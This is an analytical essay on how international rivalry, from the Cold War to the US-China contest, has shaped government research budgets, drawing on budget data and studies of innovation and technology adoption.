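Physics had closer ties to the arms race than any other civilian science, and its growth began well before Sputnik. Kaiser calculates that the number of new American physics doctorates was on course to double every 18 years in the 1930s, but doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. American universities awarded about 500 physics doctorates in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018).

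Physics jobs became scarce while the number of new doctorates was still growing. In 1962 the American Institute of Physics' placement service had 514 jobs for 449 applicants. By 1968 it had 253 jobs for 989 applicants, and in 1969, 30% of the new PhDs looking for work had received no offers. The shortage was worst in 1971, with about 20 applicants for every job. The number of new doctorates then fell from a peak of 1,600 a year to about 1,000 by the end of the 1970s, as Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts* reports.

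Physicists at the time blamed the government. In a statement published by Physics Today (1970), the American Physical Society said that interrupted and cancelled public support had affected every major field of physics. The budget figures support this. Spending on defence research fell by 18% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and the NSF's budget fell by 17% in 1969 alone.

Détente, the easing of the Cold War, probably contributed to those cuts, as did the Vietnam War and a recession. Kaiser notes that enrolments fell in nearly every academic subject in the early 1970s. Reduced rivalry can therefore at most explain why physics fell first and furthest. Comparisons with other countries make the link between rivalry and physics more convincing. In Canada, the number of physics doctorates grew more slowly than the number in all subjects during the decade after Sputnik, and in Australia advanced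 training in physics roughly kept pace with the population. The Soviet Union was most like the United States. Its number of physicists grew by 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974, more than one and a half times as fast as its number of all scientists.

Physics had another boom in the 1980s and a bust in 1992 and 1993, as the Cold War ended, according to Math Blog's *Falling Behind?*, a review of a book by the demographer Michael Teitelbaum. The physicist Chad Orzel, reporting on a talk by Kaiser, links this boom to the Reagan military build-up. In The Astrophysics Spectator, a personal commentary, an astrophysicist recalls colleagues who expected peace to free up money for science. Instead, physicists from the weapons laboratories lost their funding and competed for university jobs with newcomers from Eastern Europe. The end of the rivalry thus reduced the demand for physicists and increased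 the supply.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Department of Energy began building the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in a ring 54 miles around, under the Texas countryside. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion. The introduction to a Mindscape podcast interview with Kaiser presents the cancellation as the end of an era of plentiful money for physics, sustained largely by the Cold War.

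The collider's cancellation soon after the Cold War ended is consistent with the idea that rivalry had sustained its funding, but the project had many other problems. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion. The government was running large deficits, and many new members of Congress had promised to reduce them. Foreign governments had not contributed the money that the project's managers hoped for. About half the states had bid to host the machine, and representatives of the losing states had less reason to support it once Texas won.

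The collider's main rival, the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was also still operating when Congress cancelled the project. American physicists had wanted the collider partly because CERN had beaten them to important discoveries in 1983. If competition for scientific prestige had been enough to keep the project going, rivalry with Europe would have sustained it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Congress may have cared about losing to Europe only while physics also seemed important for defence, but that is difficult to test.

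Like the collider, NASA's space station was expensive, behind schedule and partly based in Texas. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved the station by one vote but voted against the collider by a wide margin. Later that year the US government brought Russia into the station, partly to give Russian rocket engineers peaceful work. The end of the Cold War had given the station a new foreign-policy purpose that the collider lacked.

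I would expect a cheaper collider to have survived in 1993, since Congress was increasing civilian research overall.

 The end of the Cold War made the project easier to cancel, but its cost had already made it vulnerable.

### Russian science after 1991

Russian scientists lost most of their funding as the Cold War rivalry with the United States ended. Russia spent about 2% of GDP on R&D in 1990, about 0.7% in 1992 and about 1% in 2000. GDP itself fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998. As a result, research funding in 1998 was little more than a quarter of its 1990 level in real terms. The comparison is rough because the official figures for 1990 depend on prices set by Soviet planners.

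The number of people working in Russian R&D fell from about 1.9 million in 1990 to about 0.9 million in 2000. Scientists' pay had collapsed and sometimes arrived months late, and most of those who left found other work inside Russia, often in business. Estimates of how many emigrated vary with whether they include people on temporary contracts abroad, but are usually in the tens of thousands. Emigration probably hurt Russian science out of proportion to these numbers, because foreign universities were most interested in the best mathematicians and physicists.

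If Russia had kept spending 2% of its GDP on research, the economic collapse would still have cut the budget by about 40%. The rest of the fall came from a drop in that share, and the end of the rivalry might have contributed to it. Soviet research had been heavily military, and the new government had much less reason to design weapons against the United States. But it was also struggling to collect taxes. In Hungary, which had never run its own arms race, research spending also roughly halved as a share of GDP in the first half of the 1990s. The move away from central planning could therefore have caused much of the Russian fall even if the threat had not changed.

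Russia's economy began growing again in 1999, but research spending stayed at little more than 1% of GDP in the early 2000s, so poverty alone cannot explain the low share. The government may have wanted less research without a superpower rival, or the institutes may have lost too many people to use more money well.

### A surge without a rival

Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from $13.1 billion to $26.4 billion, with support from both parties. The increase was meant to fund medical research, not to keep up with a foreign rival. According to Laird, Congress paid for it partly by cutting spending on space and energy research and partly by raising total civilian research spending.

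The doubling did not make grants easier to get for long. NIH funded about a third of applications in the late 1990s, but slightly less than a fifth in the decade before 2020. Laird, writing in 2020, blames the fall on universities' growing demand for grants. Much of the harm fell on young scientists, who spent longer in temporary posts and had less chance of a permanent one.

New researchers can face a shortage of jobs even if nobody cuts the budget. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 3% of them retire each year and funding grows by 10% a year. The field needs 130 new people annually, and universities expand to train that many. If growth stops, only the 30 retirees need replacing, but about 130 people will still graduate each year for several years because they began their doctorates during the boom. The arithmetic is the same whether funding grew because of fear of the Soviet Union or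 concern about cancer.

Energy research followed a similar course after the oil shock of 1973. Federal spending on it, adjusted with the budget office's price index for civilian research, roughly quadrupled between 1974 and 1979. It then fell by about half by 1987, after oil had become cheap again. The government was responding to a threat, but not to another country's research.

Sudden surges in research funding therefore tend to lead to boom and bust, whatever prompts them. Rivalry makes such surges more likely, because a rival's success can persuade Congress to spend a lot at once. Rivalry can also make the fall steeper if the money depends on a race that ends. NIH's grant applicants had a hard time after 2003, but the agency's budget did not fall back to its 1998 level, whereas NASA's share of federal spending had returned to its old level.

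The speed of the increase matters as well as its cause. NIH's budget doubled in five years, growing by about 15% a year. In the example, growth at that rate would leave 180 graduates competing for 30 jobs when it stopped. If the same doubling took 15 years, the budget would grow by less than 5% a year, and about 77 graduates would compete for those 30 jobs when growth stopped.

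## Research budgets in the contest between the United States and China

The Soviet Union built rockets and bombs to match American ones, but its economy was much smaller. China's research spending is now close to America's. *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to President Trump from his science adviser, calls China the first "peer-level competitor" the United States has faced in R&D spending.

If governments fund research to keep up with rivals, American public spending on research should have risen as China narrowed the gap. Koubi's model of weapons races also predicts the greatest effort when the two sides are level. The period from 2005, when China was far behind, to late 2026 is therefore a good test. American officials have said for years that China is catching up, and the statistics broadly support this, whereas budgets after Sputnik depended on officials' beliefs about Soviet science,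 which were often wrong.

### How much China spends

China spent about 245 billion yuan on R&D in 2005, roughly 1.3% of its GDP. In 2025 it spent 3.93 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of GDP, according to the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the official figures, *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). That share exceeded the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. Spending on basic research grew by 13.3% in 2025, faster than the total, but it was still only 7% of all R&D spending, while development made up more than four-fifths.

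Firms accounted for 77.4% of the spending. Universities and government institutes spent most of the remaining 890 billion yuan or so. That remainder is not exactly what the state paid, because governments also fund research inside firms and firms fund some research in universities. According to Chinese statistics from the early 2020s, the government funded a little under a fifth of R&D. If that share still holds, the Chinese state paid for somewhat more than $100 billion of R&D in 2025, at market exchange rates.

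China's government also influences research it doesn't pay for. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that Beijing requires its largest state companies to put their own revenue into R&D. The statistics count this as business spending, even though the government ordered it.

China ranks first or second in the world in R&D spending, depending on how one converts yuan into dollars. At the exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, it spent $584.5 billion in 2025, second to the United States, where companies alone spend around $700 billion a year by Kratsios's figure. But wages and rents are lower in China, and across the whole economy about 3.5 yuan buys there what a dollar buys in the United States. Converted at that rate, Chinese R&D spending is worth about $1.1 trillion, probably more than the American total.

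This conversion, at purchasing power parity, works well for the salaries of Chinese researchers but badly for imported microscopes, which cost at least as much in Shanghai as in Boston. The true comparison probably lies between the two figures, so it is fair to call the countries' research spending roughly level.

Companies account for most of this parity. The US government's R&D budget is about $200 billion a year. That is nearly twice the estimated Chinese government budget when converted at exchange rates, and about equal to it at purchasing power parity. An American official who compared only the two governments would conclude that China was still well behind or had just caught up, and might see the race as less urgent.

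### Why China spends it

China's government wanted to depend less on foreign technology well before the United States restricted its access to chips. Its 2006 plan for science called for "indigenous innovation" and set a target of spending 2.5% of GDP on R&D by 2020, which China narrowly missed. The United States put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The five-year plan that China adopted in 2021 made self-reliance in science and technology a foundation of national development. In it, the government promised that R&D spending would grow by more than 7% a year, and growth averaged 10%.

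Export controls give a country a strong reason to do its own research. Its government can free ride on a rival's published physics, but not on chips that the rival refuses to sell. Controls therefore make the two countries' research spending more like strategic complements, where more spending by one gives the other a reason to spend more, at least in the fields the controls cover.

Total Chinese R&D spending shows no obvious jump after the controls, however. It grew by about 11% a year between 2015 and 2020, slightly faster than in the five years that followed. As a share of GDP, it rose by about 0.3 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.4 in the later one, when the economy was growing more slowly. Spending was already rising before the controls, though they may have kept it growing through the slowdown or moved it towards chips.

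China's motives are also mixed. Its leaders want security against the United States and productivity growth as the workforce shrinks, and much the same research serves both aims. Basic research serves them less directly than chip research does, and its share of R&D in 2025 fell about a percentage point short of the 2021 plan's target of more than 8%.

### What Congress promised and what it paid

In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned in *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* that the country was losing its lead. They recommended increasing federal spending on basic research by 10% a year for seven years. Congress responded with the America COMPETES Act of 2007 and renewed it in 2010. Both laws authorised larger budgets for the NSF, but an authorisation only sets a target or ceiling, and the agency gets the money only if Congress also appropriates it.

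The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) lists the amounts authorised and appropriated for each year. The COMPETES laws authorised $45.6 billion for the NSF over fiscal 2008 to 2013, but Congress appropriated $40.2 billion, which was $5.4 billion (12%) less. The NSF received another $3 billion in 2009 from a law meant to fight the recession, equal to more than half of that shortfall.

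Congress promised much more in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, when China was much closer to the United States in research spending. The table gives the NSF's figures in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Authorised | Appropriated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

The gap over the four years is $26.4 billion, or 42% of what the law authorised. A one-off supplement in 2023 reduces it by about $1 billion. The Act also set targets for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the main federal funder of physics, and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Across all three agencies, Congress fell $2.7 billion short of the targets in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The gap exceeded $8 billion the next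 year, according to the Federation's *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness*.

*Fund American Science*, from the university lobby group AAU, objects that the CHIPS and Science Act provided $50 billion outright for semiconductor manufacturing but only authorised almost $200 billion for science. Chips matter to the armed forces, and the benefits of a factory mostly stay in the country, so a government worried about relative gains would favour factories over open research. Senators who wanted a factory in their own state would have the same preference, so the split does not by itself show that rivalry was the motive.

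Adjusted for inflation, the NSF's appropriation is almost no larger than it was when the warnings of 2005 were issued. At 2023 prices, it was $8.2 billion in 2005, $9.5 billion in 2020 and $8.6 billion in 2025. The $8.75 billion appropriated for fiscal 2026 is worth about $8.2 billion at 2023 prices. Over roughly the same two decades, Chinese R&D spending grew sixteenfold in yuan, not adjusted for inflation.

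Part of the reason is the way Congress divides money. The NSF shares a spending bill with the FBI, the Census Bureau and NASA, and the committee that writes the bill works within a fixed total, which is $81.1 billion in the Senate's version for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes weighing research against law enforcement and other needs with "limited resources", and the committee also had to find extra money for the 2030 census. Members of Congress can vote to authorise a larger NSF without cutting anything else, but funding it leaves less for the other agencies in the bill. Closing the 2026 gap would have taken more than a tenth of a bill that size.

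The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which settled a dispute over the government's debt limit, made this worse by capping spending for 2024 and 2025, just as the CHIPS targets were rising steeply. Congress had set those targets in response to China, but concern about the deficit limited the money it then provided.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration then proposed much deeper cuts than Congress had made. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF, 57% less than the year before. The proposal would also have cut R&D funding by 41% at NIH, 34% at NASA and 16% at the Department of Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Defence would have received 62% of all federal R&D money.

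Congress rejected most of this. It cut the NSF's budget by 3%, to $8.75 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* finds that only two of the five largest research agencies gained from the regular 2026 appropriations. Defence gained $4.9 billion, or 3%, and NIH gained 1%.

Congress increased the NIH's budget, protecting medical research at least as much as it protected the NSF, even though medical research has little to do with the contest with China. This weakens the argument that fear of China saved American science from the cuts, even if it did not produce growth. Voters' interest in cures and universities' interest in grants could explain why Congress protected both.

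The White House again asked for cuts to non-defence spending for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It requested $1.5 trillion for defence, an increase of 42%, and 10% less for everything else that Congress funds each year, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The table shows what has happened to the NSF and NASA budgets since, in billions of dollars.

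| | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8.8 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| NASA | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science only | 7.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Neither bill was law in early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version on 13 May, but the full House had not passed it by mid-November (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Senators released theirs only on 12 November. The House bill would cut the NSF's budget by 20% and NASA's science budget by 17%, while the Senate bill would modestly increase both (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December.

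The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* defends its NASA budget in the language of the 1960s, saying the money will ensure the United States "wins the race against China to the Moon". Yet the budget would rise by only 1.8%, which may not cover inflation, whereas it more than quadrupled in real terms between 1961 and 1964. Talk of a race may have helped NASA escape a cut of almost a quarter, but it has not brought an increase like that of the 1960s.

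The contest with China may also have affected which parts of NASA are safest. The House bill keeps the agency's total budget almost level but cuts science, so it protects human spaceflight better than research. The Senate would keep the science money but wants NASA to move its plan for bringing rock samples back from Mars into the human exploration programme, instead of running it "as a standalone science mission". Jerome Wiesner made a similar distinction in 1962 between the science that a Moon landing needed and other science.

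### The administration's case

In the White House's own explanation, published on 21 July 2026, Kratsios argues that the American research system produces too little for its money and has to change how it works. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research has fallen about eightyfold since 1950. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One study found that federally funded scientists spend nearly half of their research time on paperwork. Universities also collect more from the government in overheads than they accept from private funders.

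Kratsios also argues that the United States has let others profit from its discoveries. Americans pioneered much of the technology for printing the most advanced chips, but the only company that makes the machines is European. Americans also pioneered lithium-ion batteries, but Asian firms now dominate the supply chains. Kratsios would fund promising individuals more directly, try faster ways of awarding grants, and link research more closely to American manufacturing.

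Some of this is persuasive. A country can gain on a rival by spending better as well as by spending more, and a budget total that doesn't account for waste is a poor measure of effort. But falling productivity doesn't clearly support smaller budgets. If each discovery now takes more researchers, a country needs more of them to keep up its old pace. The drug figures come from an industry that pays for most of its own research, so they are weak evidence about the NSF. Kratsios himself writes that federally funded science "continues to generate a high return on investment".

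Lower overheads would also save too little to make up for the proposed cuts. Kratsios says that overheads at NIH-funded institutions average more than 40% of the direct cost of research, and that these institutions often accept 10% to 15% from private funders. If a grant pays $100,000 for research and $40,000 for overheads, a 15% rate would reduce the total to $115,000, a saving of 18%. The 2026 request would have cut NIH's research funding by 41%, so most of the cut would have had to come from research itself.

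Scientists could also face more paperwork. The NSF expected to fund only 7% of proposals under the 2027 budget request, down from 18%, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Scientists would then write about 14 proposals for each one funded, up from five or six.

In their instructions for the 2028 budget, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the budget director, asked federal agencies to raise the share of basic and other early-stage research. They also asked agencies to give priority to physics, chemistry, computing and engineering, because quantum technology, chips and fusion depend on them. A government worried about a technological rival might well choose these fields. But the 2026 request would have cut the NSF's funding for mathematics and the physical sciences by 67%, and for engineering by 75%. The administration may have changed its mind,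 or it may want these fields to have a larger share of a smaller budget. The second explanation is possible because, under the instructions, agencies must set priorities within whatever total they are given.

### Moving money between fields

The best argument for the rivalry account is that competition with China changes what governments fund more than how much they spend. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the clearest example. The White House requested $655 million for AI research at the NSF for both 2024 and 2027. This was about 7% of the NSF's budget in 2024, but it would be 17% of the much smaller budget proposed for 2027. The share for quantum research would rise from under 3% to about 6%.

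The amounts of money are less impressive than the shares. The 2026 request for AI and quantum research was slightly higher than the NSF's 2024 spending on them. According to Scientific American, the same sums for 2027 would mean cuts of 32% and 37%, so the NSF had apparently moved more money into both fields in the meantime. The administration planned instead to increase applied research on them at the defence and energy departments, favouring agencies that build things over the one that funds open university research.

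The Department of Energy's budget shows the same preference. The White House wants to cut the department's Office of Science by 15% in 2027, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Advanced computing would lose only 1%, while biological and environmental research would lose 54%. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI systems. It aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, as Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*.

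Defence spending complicates the claim that the total has not risen. Buntz reports that the Pentagon requested $220 billion for R&D in 2027. A $4.9 billion increase in 2026 amounted to 3%, so the Pentagon's R&D budget that year was probably between $145 billion and $200 billion. The cuts to civilian research that Buntz lists add up to about $18 billion. If these figures count the same things, the request would raise total federal R&D while shrinking most civilian science.

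Almost all of that increase would go to developing and testing weapons. The Pentagon's basic research funding would fall by $207 million, to $2.1 billion, and its applied research funding by $1.1 billion, to $6.1 billion, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). Rivalry could therefore be raising R&D spending, as official statistics define it, without raising spending on research in the ordinary sense. China is also only one of the administration's stated reasons for rearming, so the whole defence increase should not be credited to the race.

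### Domestic conflict and private money

Domestic politics is a better explanation than competition with China for why the White House wanted to cut the NSF by more than half. Kratsios complains that more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, up from less than 1% in 2021. The 2026 request would have ended 27 programmes meant to bring under-represented groups into science, and the 2027 request would close the NSF's social science directorate. In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the agency's governing board.

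But a dispute over diversity doesn't by itself explain a proposal to cut physics by two-thirds. The administration also wanted to shrink the civilian government, including its spending on science. The cuts are less puzzling in that light, because the people who proposed them could believe that the United States was in a race with China and still think that weapons, companies and a few chosen technologies would win it.

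Limits on total spending and competition within each spending bill are a better explanation for the shortfalls before 2025 than hostility to universities. Congress appropriated less than the COMPETES targets from 2008 to 2013 and less than the CHIPS targets from the start, even though presidents requested much more than it gave. In 2023 President Biden requested $10.5 billion for the NSF and Congress appropriated $8.8 billion.

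Private money could also make public research seem less necessary. American companies now spend more than three times as much on R&D as government and higher education combined, by Kratsios's figures, and have also become major funders of basic research. In his instructions for 2028, he tells agencies not to crowd "subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant" and to concentrate on scientific data, shared tools and other work that companies are unlikely to do.

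The White House protected AI better than almost anything else at the NSF, and it proposed the deepest cuts in fields such as social and environmental science, where companies invest much less. If private spending had driven the cuts, AI should have been among the first fields to lose money. Private spending plausibly explains the kind of AI research the government now wants to fund, but it doesn't explain the size of the cuts well. CSIS argues, much as Arrow did, that companies would not fill the gap.

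In 1957 Congress pushed a reluctant Eisenhower to spend more on research. Trump's advisers say that China has caught up with the United States, yet the White House has requested less money for civilian research two years in a row. Congress has rejected the deepest cuts, but it has not demanded increases close to those that followed Sputnik, despite what voters tell pollsters about losing ground to China.

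## Comparisons across many countries

The contest between the United States and China is a single case, and much else changed in both countries while China was catching up. Comparing many countries can help, because equally rich countries differ in how dangerous their neighbours are. If rivalry raises research effort, those with more dangerous neighbours should do more research.

Comparisons across many countries provide few independent tests, because there have been few serious rivalries and most countries with good statistics lived through the same one, the Cold War. Threat is also hard to measure. Researchers count disputes and wars or compare the sizes of armies, but these measures may not match how threatened a government feels, since it may feel safe just after a war or frightened during a long peace. Innovation can also create threats, because a country that develops better weapons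 gives its neighbours a reason to arm against it. Brummer (2020), in *International Relations and National Innovation*, found that threats, alliances and innovation all influence one another.

### Creative insecurity

In *The Politics of Innovation*, the political scientist Taylor (2016) argued that politics explains why some countries are more inventive than others. New technology creates losers, such as the owners of old factories, who press the government to hold it back. A foreign threat gives the government a reason to resist them, because better technology lets a country make its own weapons or earn the foreign currency to buy food and fuel. Taylor uses the term "creative insecurity" for the condition in which a country's leaders see more danger abroad than in conflicts at home.

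The theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual explanations of innovation. In *National Innovation Rates*, Taylor (2007) reviewed research on patent law, universities, finance and competition policy, and concluded that no institution explained innovation across countries and decades. For example, strict anti-trust enforcement seemed to help the United States, but Japan became a technological leader with weak enforcement and tight government control of trade.

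*Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, a slide presentation by Taylor, measures innovation by patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later ones cite often. Signs of domestic tension include strikes, inequality and a recent civil war, while signs of external threat include a history of foreign conflicts and dependence on imported food and energy. Taylor sorted countries' military disputes from 1975 to 1995 into five levels, from no action to war, and reported that higher levels of threat went with higher rates of innovation. None of the correlations was above 0.35, and even a correlation of 0.35 would account for only about 12% of the differences in innovation between countries.

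Taylor also compared Israel and Taiwan, which faced serious threats and became highly inventive, with Ireland and Mexico, which were safer and did less well. He called these case studies plausibility probes, meaning that they could show the theory was worth testing but could not confirm it. Israel and Taiwan also had unusually close ties to the United States. Taylor found in a 2007 paper that countries were more inventive if they had certain links with the leading innovator, such as buying its machinery or sending it students. Brummer found that alliances are generally associated with more innovation. American support might therefore explain much of Israel and Taiwan's inventiveness, although the United States might not have given that support if they had been safe.

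### Countries that fit badly

Switzerland is an obvious problem for the theory. It has not fought a foreign war since 1815, yet Taylor lists it among the five most innovative countries, along with Japan, Sweden, Canada and Germany. A defender could answer that Switzerland has few strikes and imports much of its food and fuel, so its external dangers still outweigh its domestic ones. This answer fits the theory, which is about the difference between the two. But it means that social peace could produce the same result as a powerful enemy, so we can't use the Swiss case to judge whether a rival's advance raises research spending.

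Denmark is less of a problem for Taylor's theory than it seems, because he ranks it only as a mid-level innovator. In Georgia Tech's *Taylor on Innovative Cultures* (2012), he suggested that Denmark could become a technological powerhouse if it moved 3% to 4% of GDP from other government spending into rewards for science and technology. The comparison with Switzerland is harder to explain, because Denmark had more to fear but was less inventive. Germany had occupied Denmark in the Second World War, and in the Cold War Denmark lay just across the Baltic from the Soviet bloc.

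Pakistan and North Korea have faced powerful enemies for decades without becoming broadly inventive. Neither appears in Taylor's chart of innovation against the balance of threats, which covers 34 economies, most of them rich or middle-income. Domestic conflict might explain Pakistan's record, since a civil war split the country in 1971. It is harder to explain North Korea this way, because the country has had no civil war since 1953 and has practically no strikes, which the government bans. It would therefore look harmonious on those two measures. Poverty and isolation are simpler explanations for its lack of patents.

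Both countries did build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. This suggests that threat can push a poor state to concentrate its few scientists on weapons without making the country inventive in general. Patents are a bad measure of such an effort because governments keep weapons designs secret. Brummer found that threats were associated with more patents, both in military technology and overall, but patents of either kind will miss much of what North Korea's engineers do.

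*The Politics of Innovation* (2017), a review with the same title as Taylor's book, adds that the threat must be serious but not immediate, since a government expecting an invasion would put everything into defending itself now. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers decide beforehand how much threat is too much, they can explain away any threatened country that fails to innovate by saying it was too threatened.

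Patents also measure what research produces, while the rivalry account is mainly about what governments put in. Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?* describes a study by Daniel Aum and Fei-Ling Wang that looked at China's research spending and innovation policies instead. China increased its efforts when external threats were greater than internal ones, but also when external threats faded. Aum and Wang therefore proposed a second motive, "creative ambition", for times when China wants influence more than safety. Both motives are believable, but if insecurity explains increases in dangerous years and ambition explains them in safe years, no increase could count against the theory. China's economy was also growing in both periods, which would have raised research budgets anyway.

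Threats may reduce private research. According to ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation*, a 1% rise in an index of geopolitical risk was associated with 0.18% fewer patents per company the following year, and companies avoided new, fast-changing technologies. A firm that fears war may put off risky projects while its government is starting them. National patent counts combine the two responses, so threats could correlate weakly with patents even if they strongly affect public spending.

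### Two centuries of new technology

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied nearly 160 countries over about 200 years, far more than Taylor did. They wanted to explain why many countries take up new technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They studied adoption, meaning how widely people use a technology, rather than invention or research funding. Most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, so a government can speed up adoption by building a railway or lifting a ban without paying for any research.

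In the model, established firms offer a government political support to block a new technology, and consumers offer it support to let the technology in. The government also knows that it may end up in a dispute with another country, and that the technology would make it stronger. The added strength matters most when countries are evenly matched. Suppose possible opponents' strengths are spread evenly from −10 to 10. A country that gains one unit of strength overtakes 5% of them. If their strengths run only from −2 to 2, it overtakes 25% with the same gain. The government then has more reason to let the technology in against the firms' wishes, and the firms have less reason to resist, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

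Milner and Solstad therefore used the concentration of power as an inverse measure of competition. For each state they took its average share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If s is a state's share and n is the number of states, the index is:

Concentration = √[(sum of s² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. If two of four states hold half each, it is about 0.58. The real figure has varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

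The twenty technologies range from railways, telegrams and electricity to tractors, computers and mobile phones. Milner and Solstad measured the yearly growth in each technology's use per person. They stopped counting once a technology became outdated, so that a country would not appear to be falling behind because it sent fewer telegrams. They found that a fall in concentration from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, went with an increase in yearly growth from 4.26% to 5.6%. At those rates, use would grow by about 72% over ten years instead of 52%.

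The result holds for great powers and smaller ones, inside and outside Europe, and after allowing for GDP per person, democracy, war and the pace of invention. It also holds when the index leaves out steel and energy, which are themselves signs of technology, and when the index leaves out the country whose adoption is being explained. Changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that technology was driving the balance of power in the short run, though a third factor could still have caused both.

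The size of the effect depends on the sample. The table shows how much faster use would grow if concentration fell by 0.04, based on the estimates in Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix*.

| Sample | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| All technologies | 1.3 |
| 1900–2000 only | 1.1 |
| Great powers only | 1.1 |
| Without televisions and cash machines | 1.6 |
| Without railway lines and passengers | 1.0 |
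| Without other transport | 1.9 |
| Without communications | 0.8 |

Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines because these are of little use in a conflict. The effect grew, which they took as support for their theory. But it grew even more when they left out other kinds of transport, which would include the trucks, ships and aircraft that armies need. These results therefore don't show that governments chose technologies for their military value.

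The main test also provides less evidence than its 82,567 observations suggest. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the test relies on only 188 yearly scores, and the score usually changes slowly. The link between concentration and conflict is uncertain too. Concentration accounts for 31% of the variation in the number of military disputes worldwide, but only about 1% of the variation in the share of states that enter one. The number of states has grown since the nineteenth century, so part of the apparent link may simply reflect an increase in the number of countries that could enter disputes.

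In Sweden, for example, parliament had for over 25 years refused to pay for railways, and private attempts to build them in the 1840s had failed. Large landowners feared industrialisation, and some opponents said that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War began in October 1853, and the parliament that met the next month soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways were taking almost 15% of government revenue.

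The timing is persuasive, especially since Swedes already knew that railways could move troops. But the politicians noticed a war, while the concentration of world power had fallen since 1845 by only a third of a typical change. By Milner and Solstad's own estimate, a fall that small would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Sweden is better evidence that fear of war can overcome domestic opposition than that a shift in the world balance of power can.

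Applying these findings to research funding is risky. Two superpowers held much of the world's power during the Cold War, so the period counts as relatively uncompetitive on the index. Adoption was slower then, by 1.8 percentage points a year even after allowing for concentration. Yet American federal research spending reached its highest share of GDP in 1964. Two superpowers competing with each other may spend heavily on research while most other countries face little pressure to modernise. Milner and Solstad also found no link between concentration and the invention of the twenty technologies they studied. Twenty inventions are too few to rule out a link, but the best evidence on adoption offers no support for a similar effect on research.

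### How one research funder reacts to another

In *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018) studied what other funders do when the United States spends more on research. Their data covered funding for 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014 by 398 government agencies, charities and foundations in 41 countries. The American government provided 59% of the money.

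Other governments seemed to spend more on research into a disease when the United States did, but a promising discovery or a worsening epidemic could have raised everyone's spending at once. Kyle and colleagues therefore looked at changes in American spending that came from the membership of the congressional committees that set the budget, rather than from disease or science. American medical research tends to get more money when more of a committee's members come from states with many research universities, and other governments have no reason to care who sits on those committees.

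Kyle and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they used only the changes in American spending that were attributable to the committees. When the United States spent 10% more on a disease, other governments spent about 3% less on it the next year. The fall was about 2% when charities and foundations were included. So when two countries' research budgets rise together, as those of the United States and China have, this doesn't by itself show that one is responding to the other.

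Countries where the disease was common responded most strongly to what the United States did, partly because they were already paying for research that they could cut. Funders rarely responded by ending research on a disease altogether or by funding research on one they had not covered before.

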